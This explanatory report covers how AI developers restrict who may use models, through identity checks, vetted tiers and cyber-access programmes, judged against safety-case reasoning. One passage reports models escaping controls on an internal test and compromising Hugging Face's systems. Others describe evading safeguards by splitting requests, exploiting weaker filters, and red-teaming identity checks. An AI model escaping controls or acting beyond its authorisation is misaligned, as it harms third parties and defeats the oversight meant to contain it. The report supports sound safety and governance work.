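# Restricting who may use an AI model: identity checks, vetted access and the assurance they give

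## Why developers restrict users when they cannot restrict tasks

Access restriction in AI is the practice of limiting who may use a model, rather than what the model will do for its users. Developers apply it mainly to general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks that the developer has not listed in advance. A familiar example is a chatbot that drafts letters, debugs code and explains immunology. The restrictions range from asking an applicant for a passport to selling a model only to companies under contract. Developers usually impose them because a model has a dual-use capability, an ability that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a model that can find vulnerabilities in software helps defenders fix them but also helps attackers exploit them.

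The maker of an aircraft or a nuclear plant can state what it is for and where it will run, and then argue that it is safe there. Engineers would prefer to make the same kind of argument for a general-purpose model, but its developer can't describe its uses and settings in useful detail. Specifying who may use the model is one substitute for that description.

### The safety case and the operational design domain

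A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. In the paper's sketch of a safety case for an AI model, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The scope specifies that anyone with a free online account can use the model.

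Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following fixed design rules was enough, and the use of safety cases spread as a result. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence that they are. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review.

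Scope is what matters when restricting users, and self-driving cars offer a good example of how to define it. Their makers specify an operational design domain, the conditions within which they claim the car is safe. According to Mercedes-Benz's *DRIVE PILOT First Responder Interaction Plan*, as of 2024, Drive Pilot works only on pre-approved highways in California and Nevada that have at least two lanes in each direction and no traffic lights or intersections. The car must be in moderate to heavy traffic, traveling at 40 miles per hour or less, in daylight and without heavy rain or fog. The system doesn't engage outside these conditions.

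A domain can be far wider than that. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, told Californian regulators that its cars' domain includes freeways, highways, city streets and rural roads, though only inside approved areas. A domain can be this broad as long as somebody can write its conditions down and the car can detect when it is about to leave them. According to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, EU rules make weather limits part of the approved domain and require the car to carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre (typically a controlled stop) when it reaches the edge.

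This way of working now has international backing. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, and that the regulation is built around a safety case. The January draft required makers to describe geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

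*Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, guidance from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, distinguishes a car that can drive itself under certain conditions from one that can do so under all conditions. Waymo claims only that its cars are the first kind. A general-purpose model that anybody may use for anything is closer to the second kind, which is much harder to argue for.

### Why a general-purpose model has no list

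Developers discover what tasks such a model can do after they train it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model then showed some ability to answer questions, summarise and translate, although OpenAI had given it no training data specific to those tasks. A year later, OpenAI (2020) began offering access to the larger GPT-3 models for virtually any task in English, and admitted that it couldn't anticipate all the consequences. Two years into that service, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. A list of forbidden tasks written in 2020 would probably have missed much of the misuse that mattered.

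Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the risk of general models is "intractable" to evaluate without an operational design domain, because they have too many applications. She points to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no standard procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She proposes choosing the intended uses and assessing each separately. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. For many safety-critical settings, it favours simpler systems that engineers can analyse.

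Sources disagree about whether a safety case must name a specific use. The definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which comes from the older safety literature, requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". On that wording, a model with no given application cannot meet the definition. Buhl and colleagues think a safety case for an AI model need not name a specific use, but they count who can access the model, and in what ways, among the key elements of its operational context.

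A developer that can't list the tasks a model will be used for can still list the people who may use it. This is a weaker limit, and Khlaaf's scheme gives some idea of how much weaker. She describes a domain under five headings: application, users, attack surface, protected characteristics and assets. By users she mostly means roles, such as end user or data labeller. A list of approved people fills in part of one heading and leaves open what those people will do. Even so, it may change the risk a good deal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes the general point that changes in context can materially alter a system's risks, and users are a large part of a chatbot's context.

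### The same question from different people

A model has little more than the text of a request to go on, unlike a car, which can check its own conditions using its map position and rain sensors. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. An immunology student might ask this while studying for an exam, and a vaccine developer might need the answer for work. Someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system could ask it in exactly the same words.

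When an attacker asks a question in the same words as a student or a vaccine developer, reading it more closely won't show who is asking. A model that answers all such questions will sometimes help an attacker, but refusing them all would fail the students and vaccine developers, who are surely far more numerous.

The rest of the conversation may give a careless attacker away, but the user writes that too, and anyone can claim to teach at a medical school. Wybitul applies this point to the main technical safeguards. Developers can train a model to judge whether a request is legitimate, or run a separate filter over its inputs and outputs, but both methods rely mostly on what the user chose to type. Deleting the knowledge from the model avoids that problem but takes it away from everyone. An attacker can also split a plainly harmful request into a series of smaller ones that each look harmless.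 Wybitul would instead limit sensitive answers to users with credentials that they can't make up in a chat window.

His argument covers only the grey zone. Many requests are plainly fine or plainly not, and a filter on the text is still the natural tool for those. A more awkward problem is that the harm in a grey-zone request depends on both who asks and why, and a passport establishes only who is asking. A developer that admits a certified virologist is assuming that people with that certificate rarely want to hurt anyone. That is probably true of the group, but the developer still doesn't know what this particular virologist intends.

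### Four restrictions and three questions

In rough order of strictness, developers have four ways to restrict users:

1. Identity verification. The applicant shows that they are a particular real person, usually with a document and a live photograph. Security engineers call this step identity proofing. Almost anyone with acceptable papers gets in, so the main gain is a name to attach to the account if something goes wrong.
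2. A know-your-customer check, or KYC. The seller establishes who the customer is, who controls it and what risk it poses, as banks must. A company with a real director and real papers can still fail if the seller dislikes the look of its owners.
3. A vetted tier. The developer keeps a level of access with fewer refusals, or a stronger model, for admitted users, meaning people and organisations that have passed its checks. Everyone else keeps the ordinary version. A model or behaviour that sits behind such a barrier is a gated capability.
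4. Enterprise-only access. The developer sells to organisations under contract and turns individuals away altogether.

The order reflects how many people each restriction excludes, not how much the developer knows about each user. A firm with an enterprise contract may have thousands of employees whom the developer does not know. People also use the labels inconsistently. When OpenAI began checking the organisations that use its models, one consultant in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* compared the check to the KYC rules for cryptocurrency. But OpenAI required a government-issued ID. Under the definitions above, that is identity verification, because one person's ID does not show who controls the organisation or what risk it poses.

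Part of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: who the user is, whether they may have access, and whether the same person is still using the account. When a vaccine researcher applies for a vetted tier, her passport establishes who she is. Whether she may have access depends on things such as her work, her employer and the developer's rules, and even a perfect passport check contributes almost nothing to that decision. If a thief gets her password six months later, the wrong person is using the model, even though the developer identified her correctly and was right to admit her. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, made this last point about OpenAI's check, saying that criminals get into a machine that is logging in and "just hijack the credential".

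Security engineers distinguish identity proofing, authorisation and authentication because each can fail while the others work. Identity verification establishes only who the applicant is. A KYC check also supplies some of the evidence for deciding whether to grant access, and a vetted tier requires the developer to make that decision explicitly. Under enterprise-only access, the developer leaves much of the work to the customer, which hires its own staff and usually manages their logins. As a check at admission, none of the four can establish who will be using the account next month.

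### From staged release to vetted users

OpenAI's first experiment in restricting users lasted only a few months. In February 2019 it published a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), for fear that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation and spam. In May it published a model of 345 million parameters and shared the two larger ones only with partners in AI and security research. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that a staged release leaves time between models to study risks and benefits. OpenAI claimed only to be gaining time, since it acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its work. By the end of the year it had published the largest version too, with its code and weights (the file of trained parameters), and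 nobody could restrict who used GPT-2 after that.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights on its own servers. Customers reached the model through an application programming interface (API), which let their software send in text and get text back. At first they had to apply to join a private trial, and OpenAI limited access to "approved customers and use cases". Before a customer's product could go live, reviewers asked how open-ended and risky it was and who its end users were. OpenAI was trying to restrict tasks and users together, one application at a time, which is close to what Khlaaf later recommended. Such review takes a lot of labour. The separate programme for academic researchers drew tens of thousands of applicants, and OpenAI started with a very limited number of them. OpenAI's first reason for keeping the model in-house was revenue, its second was the difficulty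 of running so large a model, and its third was control over misuse.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named the approach and set out its theory. He observed that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Sharing only part of the file doesn't work as a compromise, because recipients either know too little to use the model at all or know enough to use it for anything. A developer that keeps the file can set rules about who uses the model. In Shevlane's example, a developer worried about amateur medical diagnosis could vet users and turn away those who want the model for diagnosis, instead of removing medicine from the training data. It can also withdraw access later. These controls work only if the developer keeps the weights private, because anyone with their own copy can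 remove the safeguards or pass the model on to people the developer would have refused.

In 2020 OpenAI asked customers what they meant to build. In April 2025 it added a check of identity documents for organisations that use its API, blaming "a small minority of developers" who deliberately broke its usage policies. By 2026 some models had become good enough at attacking software that developers gave only vetted users access to the models' full cyber abilities.

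## What a restriction on users has to show in a safety case

A developer that gives only vetted users a model's full cyber abilities can claim that only trusted people can use them. That claim is too vague to test, because "trusted" might mean that the developer has seen a customer's passport or has known the customer for years. In a safety case, the developer would have to break the claim into smaller ones and specify what evidence would support or defeat each. OpenAI already accepts part of this duty. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules, the company documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could invalidate that justification.

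Take a penetration tester, someone whom companies pay to break into their own systems. She applies for a vetted tier of a model that is good at hacking. For the developer's sentence to be true, five claims have to hold:

1. The applicant is who she claims to be.
2. She meets the admission criteria.
3. The account stays with her.
4. No unvetted person uses the model through her.
5. Admitted users rarely do harm.

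### Evidence for and against each claim

The best evidence that an identity check works comes from people who try to cheat it. The developer can hire testers to apply under false names, then count how many get in and how much time and money they spend. A high pass rate among honest applicants doesn't show that the check works, since they would pass a useless one too. Even if the check stops most forgeries, a single cheap, repeatable way past it is enough to defeat the claim that it verifies identity, because attackers will use the method that works. Banks work to a looser standard. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), US law requires a bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. A developer writing a safety case would do better to estimate how often its check fails.

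To show that the users it admits are eligible, a developer needs criteria that two reviewers would apply the same way. Shah and colleagues cite US guidance that companies selling synthetic genes should verify that a customer is "a legitimate member of the scientific community". A university virologist clearly qualifies, but reviewers could easily disagree about a retired one with a laboratory at home. The developer can test for this by having a second reviewer decide a sample of applications without seeing the first decision. It can also contact applicants' employers using details that the applicants didn't supply. Frequent disagreement between reviewers would undermine the claim that admitted users are eligible, as would finding that several admitted penetration testers listed employers that don't exist.

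Because an account can change hands after admission, the developer needs continuing evidence that the person it admitted still controls the account. Shah and colleagues list warning signs that banks use, including a jump in activity, connections from high-risk countries and a change in the account's ownership. The developer could also ask some admitted users to lend their accounts to testers and measure how long it takes to notice. A stolen password disproves the claim of continued control for one account, but if most of the lent accounts go unnoticed, the developer has no basis for making that claim about anyone in the tier.

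A useful claim about unvetted people is that none of them decides what to ask the model through an admitted user. Claiming that none of them sees the model's output would be too strict, because a penetration tester passes some of it on when she sends a client her report. The claim matters most when the admitted user is a redeployer, a customer that builds the model into a product and offers it to its own users. A public chatbot running on one admitted account, for example, would make the claim false. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, treats such companies as a separate group from users, with their own security duties. A contract that forbids resale is weak evidence for the claim, because the developer may never learn of a breach. The customer's records of who its users are would be stronger evidence, especially if the developer can audit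 them.

Evidence that admitted users rarely do harm is the hardest to get. The developer can count only the misuse it detects. Even if it could detect every case, a year in which none of 3,000 users misused the model would still be compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true rate of about one misuser per 1,000 users per year. That rate would be excellent for spam, but three misusers a year may be too many for a model that can break into well-protected systems. The developer could borrow figures from similar groups, such as licensed laboratory staff, but those people had different tools and temptations. It also has to decide in advance how many cases would count against "rarely", or it will be able to explain away each one.

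### Why perfect vetting leaves the tasks open

Suppose the developer has correctly identified a penetration tester, she is well qualified, and nobody else uses her access. She can still ask for anything the model can do. She might attack a client's competitor for money, or fall out with her employer next year and attack its servers. Because the restriction doesn't limit what approved users do with the model, the developer still has to show that they seldom misuse it.

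A self-driving car's operational design domain does more than a restriction on users because it limits the hazards themselves. Mercedes-Benz's conditions exclude intersections and heavy rain, so its engineers don't have to show that the car can turn left across traffic in a storm. That hazard is absent whatever the driver wants. A list of approved users doesn't remove hazards from a model in this way. Each admitted user can still get working attack code, so the safety case rests on a prediction about how they will behave. Unlike the weather, people can also adapt to the restriction, for example by trying again with better papers after they fail the check.

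A developer can restore some limits on the tasks users may perform. Shevlane calls such rules "procedural use controls" because they govern how people get access and leave the model itself unchanged. Shah and colleagues describe a scheme in which the developer writes two policies. The user policy covers applicants' identity and trustworthiness, and may include checking them against terrorist lists and reviewing their past queries. The use-case policy specifies which uses justify access, based on their risks and benefits. Applicants submit a statement of intended use, much as researchers submit risky experiments to a review board, and the developer then checks over time whether their queries match it.

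The penetration tester's statement could list the systems that her clients have authorised her to attack. A question about another company's server would then stand out. This makes the claim about harm narrower and easier to test, since the developer needs to show only that admitted users rarely misuse the model within their declared projects or disguise other work as part of them. But it also makes the model less general-purpose for her. A developer that holds users tightly to their declarations partly returns to approving applications one at a time, as OpenAI did in 2020.

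Claims about users also don't cover harm that no user intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the controls on an internal cybersecurity test and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI acknowledges that nobody had instructed its models to target it. Better vetting of customers would not have prevented this. A safety case for a model that can act on its own needs a separate argument about what the model does when its user means no harm.

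### Prevention, deterrence and traceability

An identity check can reduce harm in three ways. Prevention means a would-be attacker doesn't get the capability. Deterrence means he could get it but decides not to, because he expects to lose his account or go to prison. Traceability means investigators can find out afterwards who misused the model.

An identity check that works as designed will admit a man with a genuine passport, a clean record and a plan to attack a hospital's computers. It may still deter him, because the developer now has his name and photograph, and the police would know where to start investigating if he went ahead. If he uses a stolen identity instead, the trace leads to the victim of the theft.

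Deterrence and traceability help a lot against some attackers and very little against others. An identity record would do little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, or a hacker whose government would never hand them over. Tracing also happens after the harm, so it helps against a fraudster who would otherwise repeat the same fraud every week, but much less against someone releasing a pathogen, whose first attack could be catastrophic.

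Prevention, traceability and deterrence each need their own evidence. Testers can measure prevention by trying to get past the restriction. The developer can measure traceability by picking requests at random and checking whether its investigators can identify the person who typed them. Deterrence is harder to measure because the people it puts off leave no record. The developer could compare misuse before and after it introduced the check, but it has usually changed the model and its filters in the meantime.

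OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 rules for models that could cause severe harm, gives identity checks the modest role of enabling traceability and stopping a banned user from creating new accounts "at scale". Under that wording, the check could succeed even if a banned user opens one more account.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed published argument about this role. It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm, where a novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The assistant refuses harmful requests, and filters check its inputs and outputs. The developer bans people who keep making suspicious requests and reports the worst offenders to the authorities. It also uses a know-your-customer check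 so that a banned novice will struggle to open another account and will probably attract suspicion by trying.

The developer tests the identity check separately. In the main evaluation, a red team (people paid to defeat the safeguards) tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests while the developer records how long it takes. The developer doesn't ban the testers, because constant bans would interrupt their search for weaknesses. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their scores. A second red team tries to get around the identity check to determine how large the penalty should be. Experts then adjust the result for methods the testers can't legally use. This adjustment matters because a serious attacker would presumably consider buying a stolen identity early on.

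The time then goes into a formula for how likely a novice is to succeed:

P_with(r/Q + E(r)) = P_without(r/Q)

P_with and P_without are the chances of success with and without safeguards after the time in brackets. Q is the number of harmful requests a novice would make to an unprotected model each day, and E(r) is the extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards, including time lost to bans. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and would ask for two a day. Without safeguards, he would have them in 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 90 days, his chance of success after 120 days is the same as it would have been after 30 days without them. The developer then estimates how many novices would persist that long.

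In this argument, a stronger identity check increases E(r), which slows and discourages attackers but never fully excludes them. If someone starts selling verified accounts cheaply, E(r) falls and the estimated risk rises. Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep testing after release for reasons like this. If a forecast shows that risk will exceed the limit, the developer must repair its safeguards or restrict access within a month. In their simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after the safeguards failed completely, but they describe the simulation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

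Their argument is hard to apply to a vetted tier. It assumes that some users are malicious and relies on slowing them down, whereas vetted users get fewer refusals because the developer assumes they aren't malicious. It also covers only novices, while vetted users are experts. Clymer and colleagues add that such a case is difficult to make when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm, which is plausibly true for a skilled attacker who needs help with one step.

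### What developers and regulators ask for

OpenAI comes closest to stating outright the claim that admitted users rarely do harm. For each plausible way a malicious user could cause severe harm, its 2025 framework requires one or more of three claims. Robustness means that users can't get the dangerous help from the model. Usage monitoring means that OpenAI will catch malicious users before they do too much damage. Trust-based access means that the people given access won't use the model in a way that creates the risk. Since one claim can be enough, OpenAI could in principle rely on trust-based access alone to address a given route to harm.

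The tests that OpenAI lists for these claims are very uneven, though it presents them as examples and not as a complete list. For robustness, they include expert red-teaming, bounties for anyone who defeats the refusals, and records of past failures. For monitoring, they include having testers try to create many accounts without detection. For trust-based access, the only suggestion is to widen access gradually while watching carefully for abuse. This test also depends on monitoring, so an admitted user who disguises his requests well would leave a clean record and make the trust claim look better supported than it is.

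AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI for not discussing what level of assurance would suffice. The passage is about models that pursue goals of their own, but the criticism seems just as fair for trusted users, since "will not use it" could mean that one user in a hundred misuses the model or one in a million.

Google DeepMind's approach has the opposite imbalance. Shah and colleagues describe vetting in much more detail than OpenAI does, and they would penalise users who let unauthorised people into their accounts. But they list three routes for red-teamers to attack (the ordinary interface, the service for customising a model with the user's own data, and theft of the model's weights), and getting through the vetting by deception isn't among them. Shah and colleagues do describe access control in AI as an emerging area, and they acknowledge that researchers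 can't yet work out the overall level of risk from how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability.

European rules treat user restrictions as one option among several. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The law firm BCLP lists staged access among the mitigations that "may be appropriate" under the Code. Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, says developers must consider the same examples, and explains staged access as giving registered users API access first and widening access after successful monitoring. On either reading, a developer could consider staged access and choose something else. The chapter's signatories also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their mitigations work, which is right for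 user restrictions because accounts can change hands at any time.

Developers that widen access in stages tend to admit the safest users first, such as established security firms they already know. A clean record among the first hundred firms therefore shows little about the next ten thousand individuals, who are harder to check and have less to lose. A developer that uses that record to justify wider access should at least report misuse separately for each group it adds.

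OpenAI says its Trusted Access for Cyber programme sorts users into tiers by trust, mission need and defensive impact. Mission need and defensive impact are good reasons to accept some risk, since a company that protects hospitals can do a lot with a better model, but they don't make its staff any less likely to misuse the model. With GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI sent some requests elsewhere and let the affected accounts regain access by joining the programme. In *Cyber Safety*, its guidance for developers, OpenAI said it planned to move from checking accounts to checking individual requests in most cases. That would spare many honest users an application, but the decision would again depend on the text of the request, which has the weakness that Wybitul pointed out.

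These rules are changing. The 2025 framework gave examples of safeguards for models at its "High" level of capability, but on 1 September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the Astra model at the level above, "Critical", for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that a new version of the framework was on the way. OpenAI has also started to write safety cases, although its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match. That document is about training, where there are no customers to vet.

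By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described several layers of protection that reduce the company's dependence on any single one. If vetting fails for an ordinary user, the model's refusals still provide some protection. In a vetted tier, the developer has deliberately weakened those refusals, so if it has misjudged someone it admitted, monitoring may be the main safeguard left.

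## Choosing which capabilities to restrict and who qualifies

A developer has to decide what to restrict before it can decide who qualifies for access. It can reserve a whole model for vetted users, give them a version of an ordinary model that refuses less, or keep everyone on the same model and restrict only certain kinds of answer.

Restricting the whole model is the simplest option. People outside the approved group can't trick the model into helping them, because they can't send it messages. But they also lose everything else the model does well. For example, a biologist who only wants help with statistics can't use a model that was restricted because it is good at hacking.

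If the developer restricts only the version with fewer refusals, the biologist can get her statistics. But anyone can then query a model that is capable of hacking, and the developer depends on safeguards to withstand attempts to get around them. Restricting particular kinds of answer is even more precise, but the developer needs a way to recognise each kind as the model produces it.

### Wybitul's proposal for restricting kinds of answer

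Wybitul proposed in 2025 that a model should refuse grey-zone requests by default and let users unlock categories of knowledge by proving something about themselves. The scheme has four parts:

1. Content categories. Experts help the developer sort sensitive knowledge by field and risk. Existing lists, such as biosafety levels, mostly rate whole organisms, so the experts have to break them into smaller pieces (purification methods, for example) and judge how often each piece serves harmless or harmful ends.
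2. A credential for each category. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.
3. A classifier. This checks whether the model's output falls into a restricted category.
4. A response. If the user lacks the credential and the classifier is confident, the system refuses and tells the user which credential is missing. If the classifier is unsure, the system might let the model answer but log the exchange and review it more closely.

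An immunology student who asked about surface proteins would therefore get a request for a biosafety certificate, which few students have. Wybitul acknowledges that some credentials may be too hard to get and that some countries don't issue them. He suggests that developers approve people without these credentials by hand in the meantime.

The classifier is the hardest part to build, and Wybitul considers three designs for it. The developer could train separate models with different knowledge. This is robust because an unauthorised user's model doesn't contain the restricted material, but it might require dozens of models. The developer could instead filter the outputs, as developers already do. These filters have to be fast, so they are sometimes less capable than the model they check, and attackers can exploit the difference. The third option is to concentrate each field's sensitive knowledge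 in a separate module inside the model and check the user's credentials whenever that module switches on. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose access to the knowledge. Wybitul calls the module design entirely theoretical, and when he wrote, nobody had validated any of the three for sorting answers by risk.

Wybitul also estimated how many requests would need verification if a developer took the crude approach of requiring it for every query about pathogens. He took a million anonymised conversations from the free and Pro tiers of Claude.ai, which Anthropic had already grouped by topic, and counted those in topics whose names contained words or fragments such as "virus", "genom" and "infect". These made up 0.85% of the total. A similar count for biology of any kind came to 2.98%. For comparison, he notes that Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters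 for a model's inputs and outputs, wrongly refuse about 0.5% of queries.

Wybitul treats 0.85% as an upper bound on the friction, since a real system would restrict much less. The figure is a reasonable guide to the friction for the average user, but a virologist might run into the check in most of her conversations. The data also leave out company accounts and the API, where a lot of professional laboratory work presumably happens. On the other hand, his keywords include "neuro" and "cell", which must inflate the count by catching plenty of work that has nothing to do with pathogens.

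A developer could use the scheme to unlock answers it now refuses or to lock answers it now gives. Unlocking can only help honest users, who can verify themselves or accept the refusal they would have got anyway. Wybitul argues that safety need not suffer if the checks are strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. That condition matters because anyone who passes gets answers that nobody could get before. Locking makes it harder for an attacker to assemble a harmful answer from innocent-looking pieces, but honest users have to verify themselves to keep the access they already had.

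For cybersecurity, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly chosen to unlock. Neither has built anything as finely divided as Wybitul's scheme.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, published in April 2026, lists the first 17 organisations in the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, including Bank of America, Cisco and the security firm CrowdStrike. The programme later had three levels, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*: the GPT-5.5 model with ordinary safeguards, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised attacks on systems.

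On 10 August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders, who look for vulnerabilities, analyse malware and respond to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for people who develop exploits (working attacks on a vulnerability) or attack systems with the owner's permission. It gives them models that OpenAI trained specially for security work.

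OpenAI can switch off the filters outside its ordinary models for a particular customer, but it also trains the models themselves to refuse some requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, would still decline many requests with the filters off, so OpenAI trained a variant for Red, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less.

OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%. Nearly all of the increase on these requests therefore came from retraining rather than from switching off the filters. The test measures how often a model responds, not whether its answers work.

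GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at some specialised tasks but worse at finding vulnerabilities and reporting them, apparently because its reports were shorter. In August, OpenAI was mainly restricting access to a model's greater willingness to help. By November, it was also restricting access to greater skill. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats the general model GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even those that Astra doesn't refuse.

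By late November, OpenAI offered the following:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
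| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A freelance researcher with Blue approval therefore faces the same safeguards as everyone else on OpenAI's newest general models, though she can use an older model that refuses fewer of her requests. Earlier in November, OpenAI said it was working to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue users.

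She also has no way to apply for Red. The August announcement offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations, but by November OpenAI accepted only organisations for Red, apart from a few individuals with exceptional access. To get Blue as an individual, she must be at least 18, verify her identity, have a paid plan and secure her account with a hardware key. Companies apply through an administrator, and governments have their own route. OpenAI may ask an organisation about its security capabilities and the defensive work it has in mind. It then considers identity, risk, intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more broadly, and a large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

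Many restrictions still apply after approval. Reduced refusals are off by default, and an organisation's administrator has to enable them for particular people or projects. Even then, OpenAI may block, slow or reroute a request that looks dangerous, and the model may still decline. Users may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. For GPT-6 Cyber, customers who use the API must also connect from internet addresses on an approved list.

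OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA. That figure doesn't separate Blue from Red, so it is little help in estimating how many people can use the most permissive models.

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

Anthropic started by restricting access to a whole model. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, it announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the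 public.

Anthropic wanted to release models of this class eventually, but first it needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to refine those safeguards on a less dangerous model. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built good enough safeguards. It was difficult to make them both strong and precise. Meanwhile, the group, which had started with about 50 organisations, was growing, and Anthropic was adding around 150 more (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*).

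Even so, in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) describes as a public version of Mythos with safeguards. Anthropic seems to have managed this by accepting imprecise safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its public models, including the later Fable 5.1, as conservative and says they block most cyber work. The public can now use Fable for nearly everything else, while Anthropic keeps the Mythos models for vetted users.

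This split made the vetted tier more important to honest defenders, because Fable refuses much of their ordinary work. Anthropic already ran a separate Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 through that programme and security partners. On 6 October it merged the programme with Glasswing and created three tiers.

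Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes who can join each of Anthropic's cybersecurity access tiers. Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents and analysing malware. Security teams can apply to protect their own organisation's systems, and smaller security firms, volunteers who maintain open-source software and individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities may also qualify. Anthropic aims to answer these applications within a few days. Red Team Access also covers authorised attacks. It is not open to individuals, and applications take a few weeks to review. Specialized Access is for a small number of organisations with permission to test systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic and the US government review these applications together, and existing Glasswing members move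 into this tier.

Anthropic's three tiers all include the same models and differ in what the safeguards block, which makes them closer to Wybitul's idea than OpenAI's tiers are. Even Red Team customers can't use the models to deploy ransomware, for example.

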